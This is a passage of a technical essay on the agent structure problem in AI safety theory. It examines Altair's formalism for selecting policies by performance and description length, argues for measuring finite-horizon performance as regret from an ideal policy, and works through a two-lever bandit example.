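# Measuring performance over finite horizons as regret relative to an ideal policy

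## Policies, environments and selection by performance

The agent structure problem is the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. It is an open question in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research concerned with describing mathematically what an agent is. Behaving like an agent means, roughly, bringing about a particular kind of outcome in many different circumstances. Being built like one means containing certain parts, such as a model of the world and a procedure that uses the model to choose actions. A natural approach is to run a large collection of systems for a limited time, discard the poor performers and examine how the rest are built. Which systems remain depends on how performance is measured, and the most obvious measure fails over a limited time.

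Whether good performance implies agent structure matters because an observer sees a system's behaviour only in the cases that someone has tried. *Behavior versus structure*, a companion page to *Agent structure problem* by the research group Dovetail, argues that agent-like structure carries over to new inputs, while agent-like behaviour may not. If good performance implied agent structure, one could use test results alone to put a lower bound on how agentic a machine learning system is. Dovetail would also welcome the opposite answer, since systems could then perform reliably across many environments without having agent structure, and the group regards such systems as less dangerous.

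### From Garrabrant's question to Altair's formalism

Much of this discussion has taken place on the forum LessWrong, whose index page *Agent-Structure Problem* lists as its earliest entry a short post by Scott Garrabrant, *Does Agent-like Behavior Imply Agent-like Architecture?* (23 August 2019). Garrabrant did not think the question was well specified. He asked whether anyone could define its vague terms so that the answer was a useful yes, and he mostly expected that nobody could. The claim is true but empty if agent-like behaviour is defined as behaviour that only an agent-like architecture can produce.

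Garrabrant also considered a giant look-up table, a program that lists what to do in every situation. Such a table can behave like an agent without containing anything that resembles one. He did not accept it as a counterexample, because finding the right entries may have required an agent. He therefore allowed the agent-like architecture to be in either the program or its causal history. This makes the claim easier to defend but less useful for learning what is inside a given program, and later versions of the problem look for the structure in the system itself.

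*Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (Wentworth, 2022) starts from a statement by Thomas Kwa, who had offered $5000 for a proof. In the amended version, the statement is that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small share of their possible states, then it very probably contains a world model and a search process. Wentworth added "robustly" later. The probability should approach 1 as, for example, the system's size or optimisation power grows. Wentworth defines a search process as a distinct subsystem that takes a goal from a fairly broad range, returns a plan for it, and otherwise barely interacts with the rest of the system. He does not accept a proof that a system merely acts as if it had these parts.

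Alex Flint, commenting on the post, doubted that the parts need to be separable. He described a planner that repeatedly draws a batch of candidate world models, checks how well each fits the evidence, and adjusts its plan slightly in light of each, giving more weight to those that fit better. He argued that it should settle on the same plan as a planner that first works out what to believe and then searches, even though no world model in its memory would sum up its beliefs. Flint conceded that his version would generally need more computation, and he thought it would be very interesting if someone showed that the most efficient version must keep modelling and planning apart. His construction is an informal sketch, but it gives a reason to expect that performance alone will not force a tidy division into parts, and that such a division will also require some limit on the resources a policy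 may use.

Alex Altair led a team of six on the agent structure problem at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, in early 2024. The rest of this discussion uses the notation from his *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, published on 29 April 2024.

### The loop between policy and environment

Altair uses the word policy for anything that turns the observations so far into a next action, whether or not it is an agent inside. Time runs in whole steps. At each step the environment is in some state s and the policy is in some memory state m, and the two exchange one bit in each direction:

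1. The environment emits an observation, obs(s), which is 0 or 1.
2. The policy updates its memory from m to a new state, Φπ(m, obs(s)).
3. The policy reads its action, again 0 or 1, off the new memory state by a function called act.
4. The environment moves from s to a new state, Φenv(s, action), and the loop begins again.

The environment's state is separate from the observation because performance depends on the state, which contains the outcomes, while the policy receives only the observation. The policy is also outside the environment, which can influence it only through observations. Real agents are part of the world they act on, but Altair sets that complication aside.

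A single environment would be a poor test, since a policy might suit it by luck, so Altair runs every policy in every member of an environment class, the set of possible worlds under consideration. The class has to be varied, because if it held only mazes without loops, and success meant reaching the end, a policy that followed the left-hand wall would always succeed, even though we wouldn't call it an agent. All the environments share one set of states, so that outcomes in different environments are comparable, but they differ in how the states change and in what the policy observes.

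Running a policy π in all the environments up to time t, the horizon, yields a collection of histories, and perf(π,t) is a single number that measures how good that collection is. Altair does not specify this function. He thinks the most natural candidate is expected utility, which assigns a value to each state and a probability to each environment, then takes the average. He suspects that something weaker might be enough, perhaps only a ranking of states from worse to better, but he does not see how to use such a ranking to compare whole collections of histories.

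With a performance number for each policy, one can select. For a required performance r, an absolute threshold, the filtered policy set is

POL(t,r) = {π : perf(π,t) ≥ r},

the set of policies that have reached at least r by time t. The question has now become whether the members of this set have agent structure.

### Look-up tables and the limit on length

Any policy that meets the performance requirement can be replaced by a look-up table that lists its action for every sequence of observations up to time t, with no change in performance. A complete policy must also specify what to do after histories that the table omits, and *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a 2026 project by the Dovetail fellow Winter Cross, uses a single default action for all of them. Cross points out that in any finite environment, finite tables can come arbitrarily close to the optimal strategy,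 so a performance requirement alone cannot exclude tables there.

Altair's remedy is to limit how long a policy's description may be. Tables are long. In his loop a table for t steps needs a row for each observation sequence of length 1, 2 and so on up to t, which makes 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵗ = 2ᵗ⁺¹ − 2 rows. That is 2,046 rows for ten steps and over two billion for thirty. If n is the greatest length allowed and len(π) is the length of a policy's shortest specification, the filtered set becomes

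POL(t,r,n) = {π : perf(π,t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}.

A table whose behaviour follows a pattern may have a much shorter equivalent that exploits the pattern, and this shorter policy can stay. Altair thinks that whatever makes the compression possible is then structure inside the policy.

The limit n must be at least the length of the shortest policy that is an agent, or it would exclude every agent. Suppose that policy takes 10,000 bits to specify and n is set to 10,000. A table with its rows in a fixed order needs only one bit per row for the action, so a twelve-step table takes 8,190 bits and is within the limit, while a thirteen-step table takes 16,382 and exceeds it. The limit therefore excludes full tables only when the horizon is long enough to make them longer than the agent. It also allows short policies that are not agents, such as the wall-follower in the maze. The formalism relies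 on varied environments and demanding performance requirements to exclude those.

### What Altair hopes to prove

Stating a result also requires a measure of structure. Altair uses struct(π), a score between 0 and 1 for how closely a policy's structure matches that of an agent. His working hypothesis is that agent structure has three parts: a world model that learns from observations, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values used to choose among those outcomes. An ideal agent scores 1, a look-up table perhaps scores 0, and he presumes that most policies also score close to 0.

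The goal is a function ϵ, depending on the horizon, the performance requirement and the length limit, such that every policy left in the filtered set satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ϵ.

Someone who knew how long a system had run, how well it had done and how large it was could then calculate the least amount of agent structure it must contain. The requirement is trivial to meet if ϵ = 1, because struct then only has to be non-negative. It becomes interesting if ϵ shrinks towards 0 as the horizon lengthens and the performance requirement tightens. Altair allows that this may not happen, because some policies may approach perfect performance with no agent structure. Whether it happens may also depend on which quantities go to their limits, and in what order.

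He does not present his statement as even a conjecture. It cannot be true or false until someone defines perf, struct, the class of policies and the class of environments, and he has specified only the input and output types of each function. Later theorems make more progress by addressing smaller parts of the problem that can be defined. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, ask whether good performance requires a world model, which they describe as one component of the larger problem. They calculate how much information an optimal policy carries about its environment, but claim nothing about the form of that information. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, shows that strong average performance on suitable families of prediction tasks requires a policy to keep track of the distinctions those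 tasks test.

### Two levers

The following example, which is not Altair's, illustrates the definitions. There are two levers, numbered 0 and 1, and two environments. In the first environment, lever 0 always gives a reward of 1 and lever 1 gives nothing. In the second, the rewards are swapped. At each step the policy pulls one lever and then observes the reward, but it receives no other information about which environment it is in. Performance is the total reward by time t, averaged over the two environments with equal weight.

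The example fits the loop if the environment's state consists of the total payoff so far and the latest payoff, both 0 at the start, and the observation is the latest payoff. The two environments then have the same states and differ only in which lever raises the total. The loop starts with an observation, so the policy receives an uninformative 0 before its first pull.

A policy that always pulls lever 0 collects t in the first environment and nothing in the second, so its performance is t/2. Every other fixed sequence of pulls, such as alternating between the levers, also gives t/2, because each pull earns a reward in exactly one of the two environments, so the two totals add up to t.

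To do better, a policy must let its observations affect its actions, and one bit of memory is enough for that. Suppose the memory stores the number of a lever, starting with 1. The policy keeps this number when the observation is 1 and switches to the other number when the observation is 0, then pulls the lever whose number is stored. The empty first observation switches the memory to 0, so the policy begins with lever 0. In the first environment, lever 0 gives the reward, so the policy stays with it and the total is t. In the second, the first pull gives no reward, so the policy moves to lever 1 and stays there, and the total is t − 1. Its performance is therefore t − 1/2, which is 9.5 after ten steps, compared with 5 for any policy that ignores its observations.

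With a threshold of 6 at ten steps, the filter keeps the switching policy and discards all the fixed sequences. It is harder to say whether the switching policy has any agent structure, and we can't score it until someone defines struct. From the second pull onwards, its one bit of memory records which lever gives the reward. One could generously call that a very small world model, but the policy doesn't compare plans.

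Raising the threshold to leave only the most agent-like policies can discard every policy, including the agents. Only finitely many courses of action are possible by any fixed time, so performance has a maximum, and no policy can reach a threshold above it. For example, no policy can score 11 after ten pulls that each give a reward of at most 1. The usual fix is to judge a policy by its regret, which is the ideal performance by time t minus the policy's own performance by that time.

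## Why an absolute threshold can eliminate every policy

Altair argues by counting the possible performances. By time t, a policy has chosen between two actions t times, so there are 2ᵗ possible action sequences and at most 2ᵗ possible performances. If t stays fixed while the required performance r keeps rising, r eventually exceeds the largest of these performances, leaving the filtered policy set empty.

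The conclusion is right, but the count only works for a single environment, and Altair's filter runs every policy in a class of environments.

### Counting decision rules

In a single deterministic environment, a policy produces one string of t actions, and there are 2ᵗ such strings. In a class of environments, the same policy can produce different strings in different environments because it receives different observations. Over three steps, the switching policy from the two-lever example pulls 0, 0, 0 in the first environment and 0, 1, 1 in the second. No single string describes this policy, so we have to count decision rules instead, each of which specifies the action to take after every possible observation history.

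For the levers, a rule for t = 3 needs one entry for the first pull, which the policy makes before it has learned anything. It needs two entries for the second pull, which can follow either of two observations, and four for the third, which can follow any of four pairs of observations. Each of these seven entries can be either of two actions, so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules. For t steps there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ᵗ⁻¹ = 2ᵗ − 1 entries and therefore 2^(2ᵗ − 1) rules. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same formula for any finite numbers of actions and observations. *Mixed Integer Linear Programming For Exact Finite-Horizon Planning In Decentralized Pomdps* (2007) draws each rule as a tree, with actions at the nodes and observations on the branches, and its three-step example also has seven nodes.

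The number of rules grows very quickly, from 32,768 at four steps to over two billion at five and a 308-digit number at ten. If the first observation can vary, as Altair's loop allows, a rule has one entry for each row of a full look-up table. At three steps, that means 14 entries and 16,384 possible rules.

A rule doesn't need separate entries for the policy's own past actions. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) explain in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that a deterministic policy can work out its past actions from its observations, so two rules that differ only after histories the policy would never produce behave the same way. If histories included actions, the three-step rule would have 21 entries and there would be over two million rules, most of them duplicates.

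Altair's conclusion still holds with the larger count. The number of rules is enormous but finite for every t, and each rule has one performance, even if the environments involve chance, provided performance is an expected value. So there is a highest performance, and any threshold above it eliminates every rule.

### The ceiling with two levers

In the example, the first pull is right in exactly one of the two environments, so it always contributes 1/2 to the average. It also reveals which environment the policy is in, since only one environment returns a reward. The policy can then act independently in each environment. It has t − 1 pulls left in each, and every correct one adds another 1/2. The possible performances are therefore 1/2, 1, 3/2 and so on up to t − 1/2.

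At t = 3 there are four pulls after the first, two in each environment. The 128 rules divide up like this:

| Performance | Correct pulls after the first (of 4) | Rules with this performance | Rules kept by a threshold at this value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 8 | 128 |
| 1 | 1 | 32 | 120 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 48 | 88 |
| 2 | 3 | 32 | 40 |
| 2.5 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | not possible | 0 | 0 |

The eight rules at the top either start with lever 0 and switch if it gives no reward, or start with lever 1 and switch if that gives no reward. Each version appears four times because two of the seven entries are for histories that never occur, so their values don't matter. All the rules that ignore their observations score 1.5.

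A threshold of 3 eliminates every policy, even though a total of 3 is possible in each environment taken separately. Always pulling lever 0 achieves it in the first environment, and always pulling lever 1 achieves it in the second. No policy can achieve it in both, because it has to make its first pull before it knows which environment it is in. A threshold can therefore look reasonable when checked against each environment separately and still eliminate every policy.

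A limit on description length can lower the ceiling further. If the limit leaves no room for memory, a policy can react only to its latest observation. A policy that always pulls the same lever scores 1.5 at t = 3. One that pulls one lever after a reward and the other after no reward scores 1, because in one environment it leaves the rewarding lever as soon as it finds it, and in the other it never finds it. The ceiling for such policies is therefore 1.5, so a threshold of 2 eliminates them all. Amato notes that, in general, policies that depend only on the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than policies that use the whole history.

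### Ceilings without a finite count

Altair would prefer an infinite environment class, and he does not specify whether policies and environments involve chance or how many actions there are. How well the counting argument works depends on these choices.

Allowing infinitely many environments doesn't add any decision rules. A policy can act differently in two environments only if its observations differ, and over three steps the levers policy still has to act on only seven histories. So there are still at most 128 performances. The remaining requirement is that each performance is finite. If performance is a probability-weighted sum over the environments, as in Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, it can be infinite when there are infinitely many environments.

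In the lever example, suppose there are infinitely many pairs of environments, and the correct lever gives a reward of 2 in the first pair, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on. The pairs have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the policy observes only whether a pull gave a reward, not how large it was. The first pull is correct in one environment of each pair, so each pair adds 1/2 to its expected reward. Over infinitely many pairs, this gives every policy infinite performance after one pull, so no threshold, however high, eliminates any of them.

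If the probabilities fall faster, performance has a ceiling again. With probabilities of 3/4, 3/16, 3/64 and so on, the average payoff of the paying lever is 3. Every policy's performance is then three times what it was in the original example, so the ceiling at three steps is 7.5, even though the payoffs in individual environments have no upper limit.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, proved a much more general version of this problem. He considered an agent that gives some probability to every computable environment and assigns a utility to the whole endless sequence of its perceptions. If that utility is unbounded above and a program can find sequences with arbitrarily high utility, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. The proof finds environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. His theorem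 concerns an endless future and not a fixed horizon, but the cause is the same as with the levers. The simplest remedy he suggests is a bounded utility function, which guarantees that the sum converges.

The measure in Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) scores an agent across all computable environments with finite total reward, giving simpler environments more weight. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes the restriction to finite total reward as a technical constraint that bounds the sum of rewards. The weights add up to no more than 1, so if the total reward is at most 1 in every environment, no agent can score above 1, even though the measure covers infinitely many environments and sets no time limit.

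Randomised policies need a separate argument, because there are infinitely many of them even at t = 1. A policy might choose a decision rule at random before it starts, or choose each action at random as it goes along. The two methods are equivalent here. *Successor Feature Sets* (2021) treats every policy as a mixture of deterministic trees and points out that one can delay each random choice until just before it affects an action. The expected performance of a mixture is a weighted average of the performances of its rules, so it can't be higher than the best of them. Oliehoek and colleagues prove that a team of agents that share a reward has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic, and a single agent is a special case of such a team.

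Randomising between policies gives expected performances between the deterministic ones. At t = 3, a policy that uses the switching rule with probability p and otherwise always pulls lever 0 has an expected performance of 1.5 + p, which can be anything from 1.5 to 2.5. Randomising therefore makes infinitely many expected performances possible, but it doesn't raise the maximum.

This depends on performance being an expected value. If we instead run a policy once in each environment and average the two totals, a policy can meet a threshold of 3 by luck. A policy that picks its first lever by a coin toss, and switches if that lever doesn't pay, guesses right in both environments a quarter of the time, and then scores 3 after three pulls. Even under this measure, no policy can score more than 3, since each pull pays at most 1.

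With infinitely many actions, payoffs may have no upper bound. If a policy can name any whole number and receive that number as its payoff, raising the threshold r never eliminates every policy. There is also no best policy, so regret cannot be measured relative to one. Oliehoek and colleagues assume finite sets of actions and observations and describe infinite ones as very difficult to deal with even for a single agent.

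If performance has an upper bound, a threshold above that bound eliminates every policy, even when there are infinitely many actions. Suppose naming the number a at each step pays 1 − 1/a. Performance over t steps can then come arbitrarily close to t but never reach it, so even a threshold of exactly t eliminates every policy. With finitely many policies, at least one reaches the highest possible performance, so a threshold set exactly at that level leaves at least one policy.

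An endless horizon can have the same effect with only two actions. Suppose a policy may press a button once, and pressing it at step k gives a reward of 1 − 1/k. Pressing one step later always gives more, but never pressing gives nothing, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that an optimal policy exists for a broad class of agents if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that two histories have nearly the same utility if they agree for long enough. The button example violates this condition because a history in which the policy presses very late agrees for a long time with one in which it never presses, yet the first has a utility of almost 1 and the second has a utility of 0. At any fixed horizon t, a best policy exists, which is to press at step t.

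### What an empty set does to the theorem

If the filtered set is empty, Altair's inequality, struct(π) ≥ 1 − ϵ, holds automatically because the set contains no policy that could violate it. For example, since no policy scores at least 3 after three pulls, it is true both that every policy with that score contains a world model and that every such policy contains none.

One can therefore "prove" a version of the hoped-for limit without knowing anything about agents. Let ϵ be 1 when r is at or below the ceiling for time t, and 0 otherwise. The inequality holds trivially when ϵ is 1, and it holds vacuously when ϵ is 0 because no policies remain. For any fixed t and n, ϵ goes to 0 as r goes to infinity. This proof would work for any definition of struct, including one that scored policies at random.

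One of the fallback limits Altair lists has this form, with t and n fixed and r going to infinity. He has already replaced r with the gap from ideal performance by that point, so the r is probably left over from his earlier notation. Taken literally, though, the trivial ϵ satisfies this limit.

Letting t and r rise together doesn't help unless one also specifies how fast each rises. In the lever example, if r = t, the set is empty at every horizon and ϵ can always be 0. If r = t/2, the set always includes the policy that pulls only lever 0. If this policy has a structure score of 0, ϵ must be 1 at every horizon. Both t and r go to infinity in each case, so ϵ has no single limit. Whether the theorem is trivial, false or interesting depends on how r compares with what policies can achieve at time t.

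When no systems qualify, Altair's version is trivially true, but Wentworth's may have no definite meaning. Wentworth's version concludes only that a qualifying system very probably has the required parts. If "probably" refers to the share of qualifying systems that have those parts, that share is zero divided by zero.

One can still apply a bound to a particular system. Dovetail points out that developers usually train machine learning systems to within a certain loss, which one could probably translate into the performance requirement. If r is the performance that an existing system has reached, the filtered set contains at least that system. The problem arises in the limit, where tightening the requirement is supposed to give stronger conclusions. Stating the theorem only for thresholds that some policy can meet removes the trivial cases, but the tightest requirement is then the ceiling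 itself, and how demanding a threshold is depends on how far below the ceiling it lies.

### A fixed threshold over a growing horizon

In Altair's argument, t is fixed and r rises. A different problem appears if r stays fixed while t grows. Suppose that r = 10 in the example with two levers. The ceiling is t − 1/2, so at ten steps it's 9.5 and no policy passes. At t = 11 the ceiling is 10.5 and some policies pass, but only those that make at least 19 correct pulls out of the 20 that follow the first pull, ten in each environment.

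The requirement then gets easier to meet with every step. At t = 19, a policy needs only 19 correct pulls out of 36. At t = 20, the policy that always pulls lever 0 reaches 10 and passes, as does every other policy that ignores its observations, even though none of them has learned anything. By t = 96, the set includes even a policy that chooses the paying lever only one time in ten after its first pull.

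Before t = 11, no policy meets the threshold. From t = 11 to t = 19, the threshold works as desired, since some policies pass and all of those use their observations. From t = 20, a policy can pass without learning, just by running long enough. Altair's objection doesn't apply to these later horizons, where many policies pass. Longer runs were meant to let agents pull ahead of simpler policies, and they do. At twenty steps the switching policy has 19.5 and the constant policy has 10, but both meet the fixed requirement of 10.

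### Average payoff per step

One could object that the threshold should apply to the average payoff per step, not to total reward. With two levers, the highest achievable average is (t − 1/2)/t = 1 − 1/(2t), which rises towards 1, while the constant policy's average stays at 0.5. A threshold of 0.95 can then be met from t = 10 onwards, but never by a policy that ignores its observations. The same threshold therefore works at every horizon of at least ten steps, without any need to calculate regret.

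This works well for the levers because the ceiling is already known. A threshold of 0.95 is sensible only because the right lever gives a reward of 1 every time. If the right lever gave 0.6 and the other nothing, no policy could average 0.95 at any horizon, so the set would always be empty. If the right lever gave 1 and the wrong one 0.96, the constant policy would average 0.98, and every policy would pass from the first step. In all three versions, the task is to find the better lever and stay with it. Adding environments in which neither lever gives a reward would also lower the ceiling without changing what a good policy should do in the others.

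Average reward is also a suitable measure only if rewards keep coming. In a maze that gives a single reward of 1 for reaching the exit, the average after t steps is at most 1/t. No policy can meet a threshold of 0.95 from the second step onwards, and any other fixed positive threshold eventually becomes unreachable too. Total reward would suit this maze better, but whoever chooses the measure has to know beforehand that the maze gives only one reward.

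Some research uses fixed thresholds on average payoff and deals with the problem openly. In a multi-armed bandit, a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose average payoffs it doesn't initially know. In *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits*, Feng, Ma and Zhu (2024) study learners that look for any arm whose average payoff is above a given threshold. They measure a learner's satisficing regret, the total amount by which the average payoffs of its chosen arms fall short of the threshold. The threshold comes from outside the bandit problem. For example, a cloud service operator may have promised that at least 99% of requests will meet a time limit, and doesn't need the best possible configuration.

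When some arm meets the threshold, the method of Feng and colleagues keeps the expected satisficing regret below a constant, however long the learner runs. If no arm meets it, their guarantee is instead on standard regret, which compares the learner with the best arm available. *Multi-User mmWave Beam and Rate Adaptation via Combinatorial Satisficing Bandits* (2026) takes the same approach for a wireless network with a target for average throughput. When no assignment of beams and data rates can reach the target, the paper shows that standard regret grows no faster than the square of the logarithm of the running time.

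Even where a fixed threshold is the natural goal, researchers use the best achievable payoff as a fallback, so a learner can still do as well as possible when its target turns out to be unreachable. Altair's filter has no such fallback and discards every policy that misses the threshold.

The best arm's average payoff also matters when it exceeds the threshold. The constant in Feng and colleagues' guarantee grows in inverse proportion to the distance between the two. They also prove that for a finite number of arms, no method can avoid a loss of roughly this form. A threshold of 0.95 is therefore much harder to meet when the best arm averages 0.96 than when it averages 1. Some earlier methods they describe assume that the learner is given the best average payoff, and another assumes that it is given the distance between that payoff and the threshold.

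In the agent structure problem, no outside requirement sets the threshold. It only serves to pick out policies that do well given what is possible, so it has to be set relative to what is possible. Nayebi's theorems already do this by assuming low average regret rather than a fixed level of performance.

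## Selecting by the gap from ideal performance, and which policies remain

Altair's repair is to measure how far a policy falls short of ideal performance. He writes δ for the shortfall and POL(t,δ,n) for the new filtered set, but he never spells out which policies belong to it. The natural definition is

POL(t,δ,n) = {π : Best(t) − perf(π,t) ≤ δ and len(π) ≤ n}.

For now, Best(t), the ideal performance by time t, is the highest performance that any policy can reach, however long its description, without being told which environment it is in. A policy's regret, or gap, is Best(t) − perf(π,t), and δ is the largest gap a policy may have and still stay in the set.

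With two levers, Best(t) is t − 1/2, and every wrong pull after the first adds 1/2 to a policy's gap. The switching policy makes no such mistakes, so its gap is 0 at every horizon.

### When the set contains a policy

The set is non-empty for every δ ≥ 0 exactly when some policy of length at most n attains Best(t). If such a policy exists, its gap is 0, so it belongs to the set for every δ ≥ 0. Conversely, if the set is non-empty for every δ ≥ 0, then at δ = 0 it contains a policy whose performance is at least Best(t). No policy can exceed Best(t), so that policy attains it.

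The repair therefore works for every δ only if the length limit allows an ideal policy. If the limit rules out memory, the best lever policy is constant and has a gap of (t − 1)/2. The set is empty whenever δ is smaller than this gap, which grows with t, so any fixed δ eventually gives an empty set. Defining the ideal as the best performance within the length limit would avoid the problem, but that is a different standard with its own consequences.

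Altair requires n to be at least the length of some agent, and he presumes that the most agent-like policy has ideal performance, "at least in the long run". That qualification could cover a cautious policy that tries lever 0, then lever 1, and from then on pulls whichever gave a reward. Its average loss per step shrinks towards 0, which is one way of being ideal in the long run. But it gets t − 1 in both environments, so its gap is 1/2 at every horizon from the second step onwards, and selecting with any δ below 1/2 excludes it.

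In *A vast space of compact strategies for effective decisions*, Ma and Hermundstad (2024) studied a task in which no small policy is ideal. An animal looks for food at two ports that give rewards at random, and the better port changes from time to time. The ideal strategy keeps a degree of belief about which port is currently better and updates it after every choice. Doing this perfectly requires arbitrarily fine precision. A program with a fixed number of memory states can only approximate the belief, and in the setting they chose, the best two-state program does much worse than the ideal. If n allows only programs of a fixed size, a small enough δ excludes them all.

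A length limit also makes the policy class finite. There are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 binary strings of at most n bits, counting the empty one, and each describes at most one policy. So if every policy's performance is finite, some policy within the limit performs best. If its gap from ideal performance is g, the set is non-empty when δ ≥ g and empty when δ < g. The gap g is 0 when the limit allows an ideal policy.

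### A threshold that moves with the horizon

Rearranging the inequality Best(t) − perf(π,t) ≤ δ gives

perf(π,t) ≥ Best(t) − δ.

Selecting policies with regret of at most δ is therefore the same as requiring performance of at least r(t) = Best(t) − δ. At any single horizon, this method and a fixed performance threshold rank policies in the same order and can select the same sets. They differ when the horizon changes, because r(t) rises with the best achievable performance. They also differ when someone makes the requirement stricter, because only a fixed threshold can rise above Best(t).

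For the levers with δ = 1, the threshold is t − 3/2. A policy passes if it makes at most two wrong pulls after the first, counting both environments together. There are 2(t − 1) such pulls. If two decision rules count as one behaviour when they act alike in both environments, there are 2²ᵗ⁻¹ possible behaviours by time t:

| Horizon t | Threshold r(t) | Performance of the constant policy | Its gap | Behaviours that pass | All behaviours |
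|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 22 | 32 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 44 | 128 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 74 | 512 |
| 10 | 8.5 | 5 | 4.5 | 344 | 524,288 |

The constant policy's gap is (t − 1)/2, so it passes the regret filter through t = 3 and drops out at t = 4. With a fixed threshold of 10, it instead failed at first and passed from t = 20 onwards. The number of behaviours that pass the regret filter still grows, but their share falls from all of them at two steps to fewer than one in a thousand at ten.

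Subtracting a constant from Best(t) is one way to set a threshold that changes with the horizon. Other ways are to require 90% of Best(t) or to keep only the policies that perform best at each horizon. The set stays non-empty as long as the threshold never exceeds the best performance achievable within the length limit.

### Which way δ should go

The smallest ϵ that satisfies Altair's inequality, struct(π) ≥ 1 − ϵ, for every remaining policy is 1 minus the lowest structure score among them. If any of them scores 0, the smallest ϵ is 1.

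In the main limit in Altair's post, ϵ goes to 0 for every n as t and δ both go to infinity. This can't be right if δ is a permitted gap, because a larger δ makes the filter more lenient. The worst lever policy gets every pull after the first wrong, so its performance is 1/2 and its gap is t − 1. A δ of t − 1 or more therefore admits every policy within the length limit. A joint limit has to hold however t and δ grow, including when δ = t. In that case the constant policy always stays in the set, and if its structure score is 0, ϵ stays at 1.

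Altair also lists two weaker limits. One sends r to infinity at a fixed t. If r should have been δ, this limit would admit every policy. The other sends t to infinity at a fixed δ and makes sense as written.

The sensible correction to the main limit is to send δ to 0 while t goes to infinity. Altair expects agent structure to increase with the required performance, and raising r(t) at a given horizon means lowering δ. He probably replaced r with δ without reversing the direction of the limit. *What structure is and why it matters*, a talk from the same project, supports this reading because it presents the hoped-for theorem as one about nearly optimal behaviour that doesn't take too long to describe.

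### The smallest gap

At a fixed horizon, lowering δ soon stops having any effect. For deterministic lever policies, every gap is a multiple of 1/2, so a δ of 0.4 leaves the same policies as a δ of 0. Performance up to time t can't separate these policies any further. They behave either like the switching rule or like its mirror image, which starts with lever 1.

The length limit allows only finitely many policies, which have finitely many gaps, so every example has a smallest positive gap unless all the policies within the limit are ideal. That gap may be tiny. If the first lever environment has a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, each wrong pull in the second environment after the first pull adds 0.1 to the gap, so δ has to fall below 0.1 before only ideal policies remain. The policy that always pulls lever 0 then has a gap of 0.1(t − 1). With δ = 1, it remains until t = 11, compared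 with t = 3 when the environments are equally likely.

Without a length limit, randomised policies can have arbitrarily small positive gaps. A policy that uses the switching rule with probability p and otherwise always pulls lever 0 has a gap of (1 − p)(t − 1)/2, which shrinks to 0 as p approaches 1. Lowering δ keeps removing such policies, and at δ = 0 the only randomised policies left are those that choose among ideal rules. A length limit also rules out arbitrarily small positive gaps, since policies with limited descriptions can specify only finitely many probabilities.

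### How long a look-up table stays

A policy with a gap of 0 by time t may do anything after time t. One such policy is a look-up table that lists the ideal pull for every history up to t and takes a default action afterwards. No value of δ can exclude it at that horizon, so we have to lower n or lengthen the run.

A table that is correct for the first m pulls and then always pulls lever 0 stays correct in the first environment, where lever 0 is right. In the second, every pull after the first m is wrong, so the gap is (t − m)/2 once t exceeds m. The table remains while this gap is at most δ, so it drops out when t exceeds m + 2δ. The constant policy is the case m = 1, so it drops out at t = 4 when δ = 1.

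After step m, the table earns 1/2 per step, as the constant policy does. Cross proves a similar result in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* for environments that grow in size. As they grow, a table meets more and more situations it doesn't list, so its performance can't keep growing faster than that of a policy that always takes the default action. Such a table does well in the long run only if always taking the default action does well, and it shouldn't in a varied enough class of environments.

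How large m can be depends on n and on how the table stores its entries. The following figures are for n = 10,000 bits and leave out the short program that searches the table:

| What the table stores | Largest m | Last horizon at which it stays if δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One action for every possible history, in a fixed order | 13 | 15 |
| Only the histories that occur under ideal play, each written out with its action | 99 | 101 |
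| One action for each step number, listed separately for a first pull that paid and one that didn't | 5,000 | 5,002 |

The differences are large because so little can happen in the lever example. There are 2ᵐ − 1 possible histories up to the m-th pull, but only 2m − 1 of them can occur under an ideal policy: one before the first pull and two before each later pull. In an environment class where every history could occur, the two shorter kinds of table would lose their advantage. So the talk's statement that tables grow exponentially with the number of time steps depends on a rich environment class.

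*Ruling Out Lookup Tables* derives a lower bound on the length of a table that stores some representation of each input and its output. The post assumes the most efficient code possible, which gives frequent entries short codewords. If a table covers N histories and outputs each of two actions half the time, the bound is N × log₂(8N) bits. At most about 790 histories fit into 10,000 bits, so with two levers no table of this kind can be correct for more than about 396 pulls.

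The 5,000-step table in the last row exceeds that figure because it finds each action by its position instead of storing its inputs. The bound therefore doesn't cover everything one might reasonably call a look-up table. A commenter on the post makes a related objection about tables that transform the input before looking it up. But a position-based table also grows with the number of entries, so a fixed length limit still excludes it at long enough horizons.

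Another commenter objects that looking up an answer and computing it lie on a spectrum. The author agrees that hybrids exist, such as a program that squares a number's remainder modulo 10 by calculating the remainder and then finding its square in a ten-row table. The author counts this as computing the function, because the program has a fixed length and gives the right answer for every input.

By this standard, the switching policy also computes its action, even though it fits in a four-row table. Each row pairs one of the two levers the policy may have stored with one of the two possible observations, and gives the lever to pull next. The length limit excludes tables of whole histories, but not tables that use a short summary of the history.

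### The order of the limits

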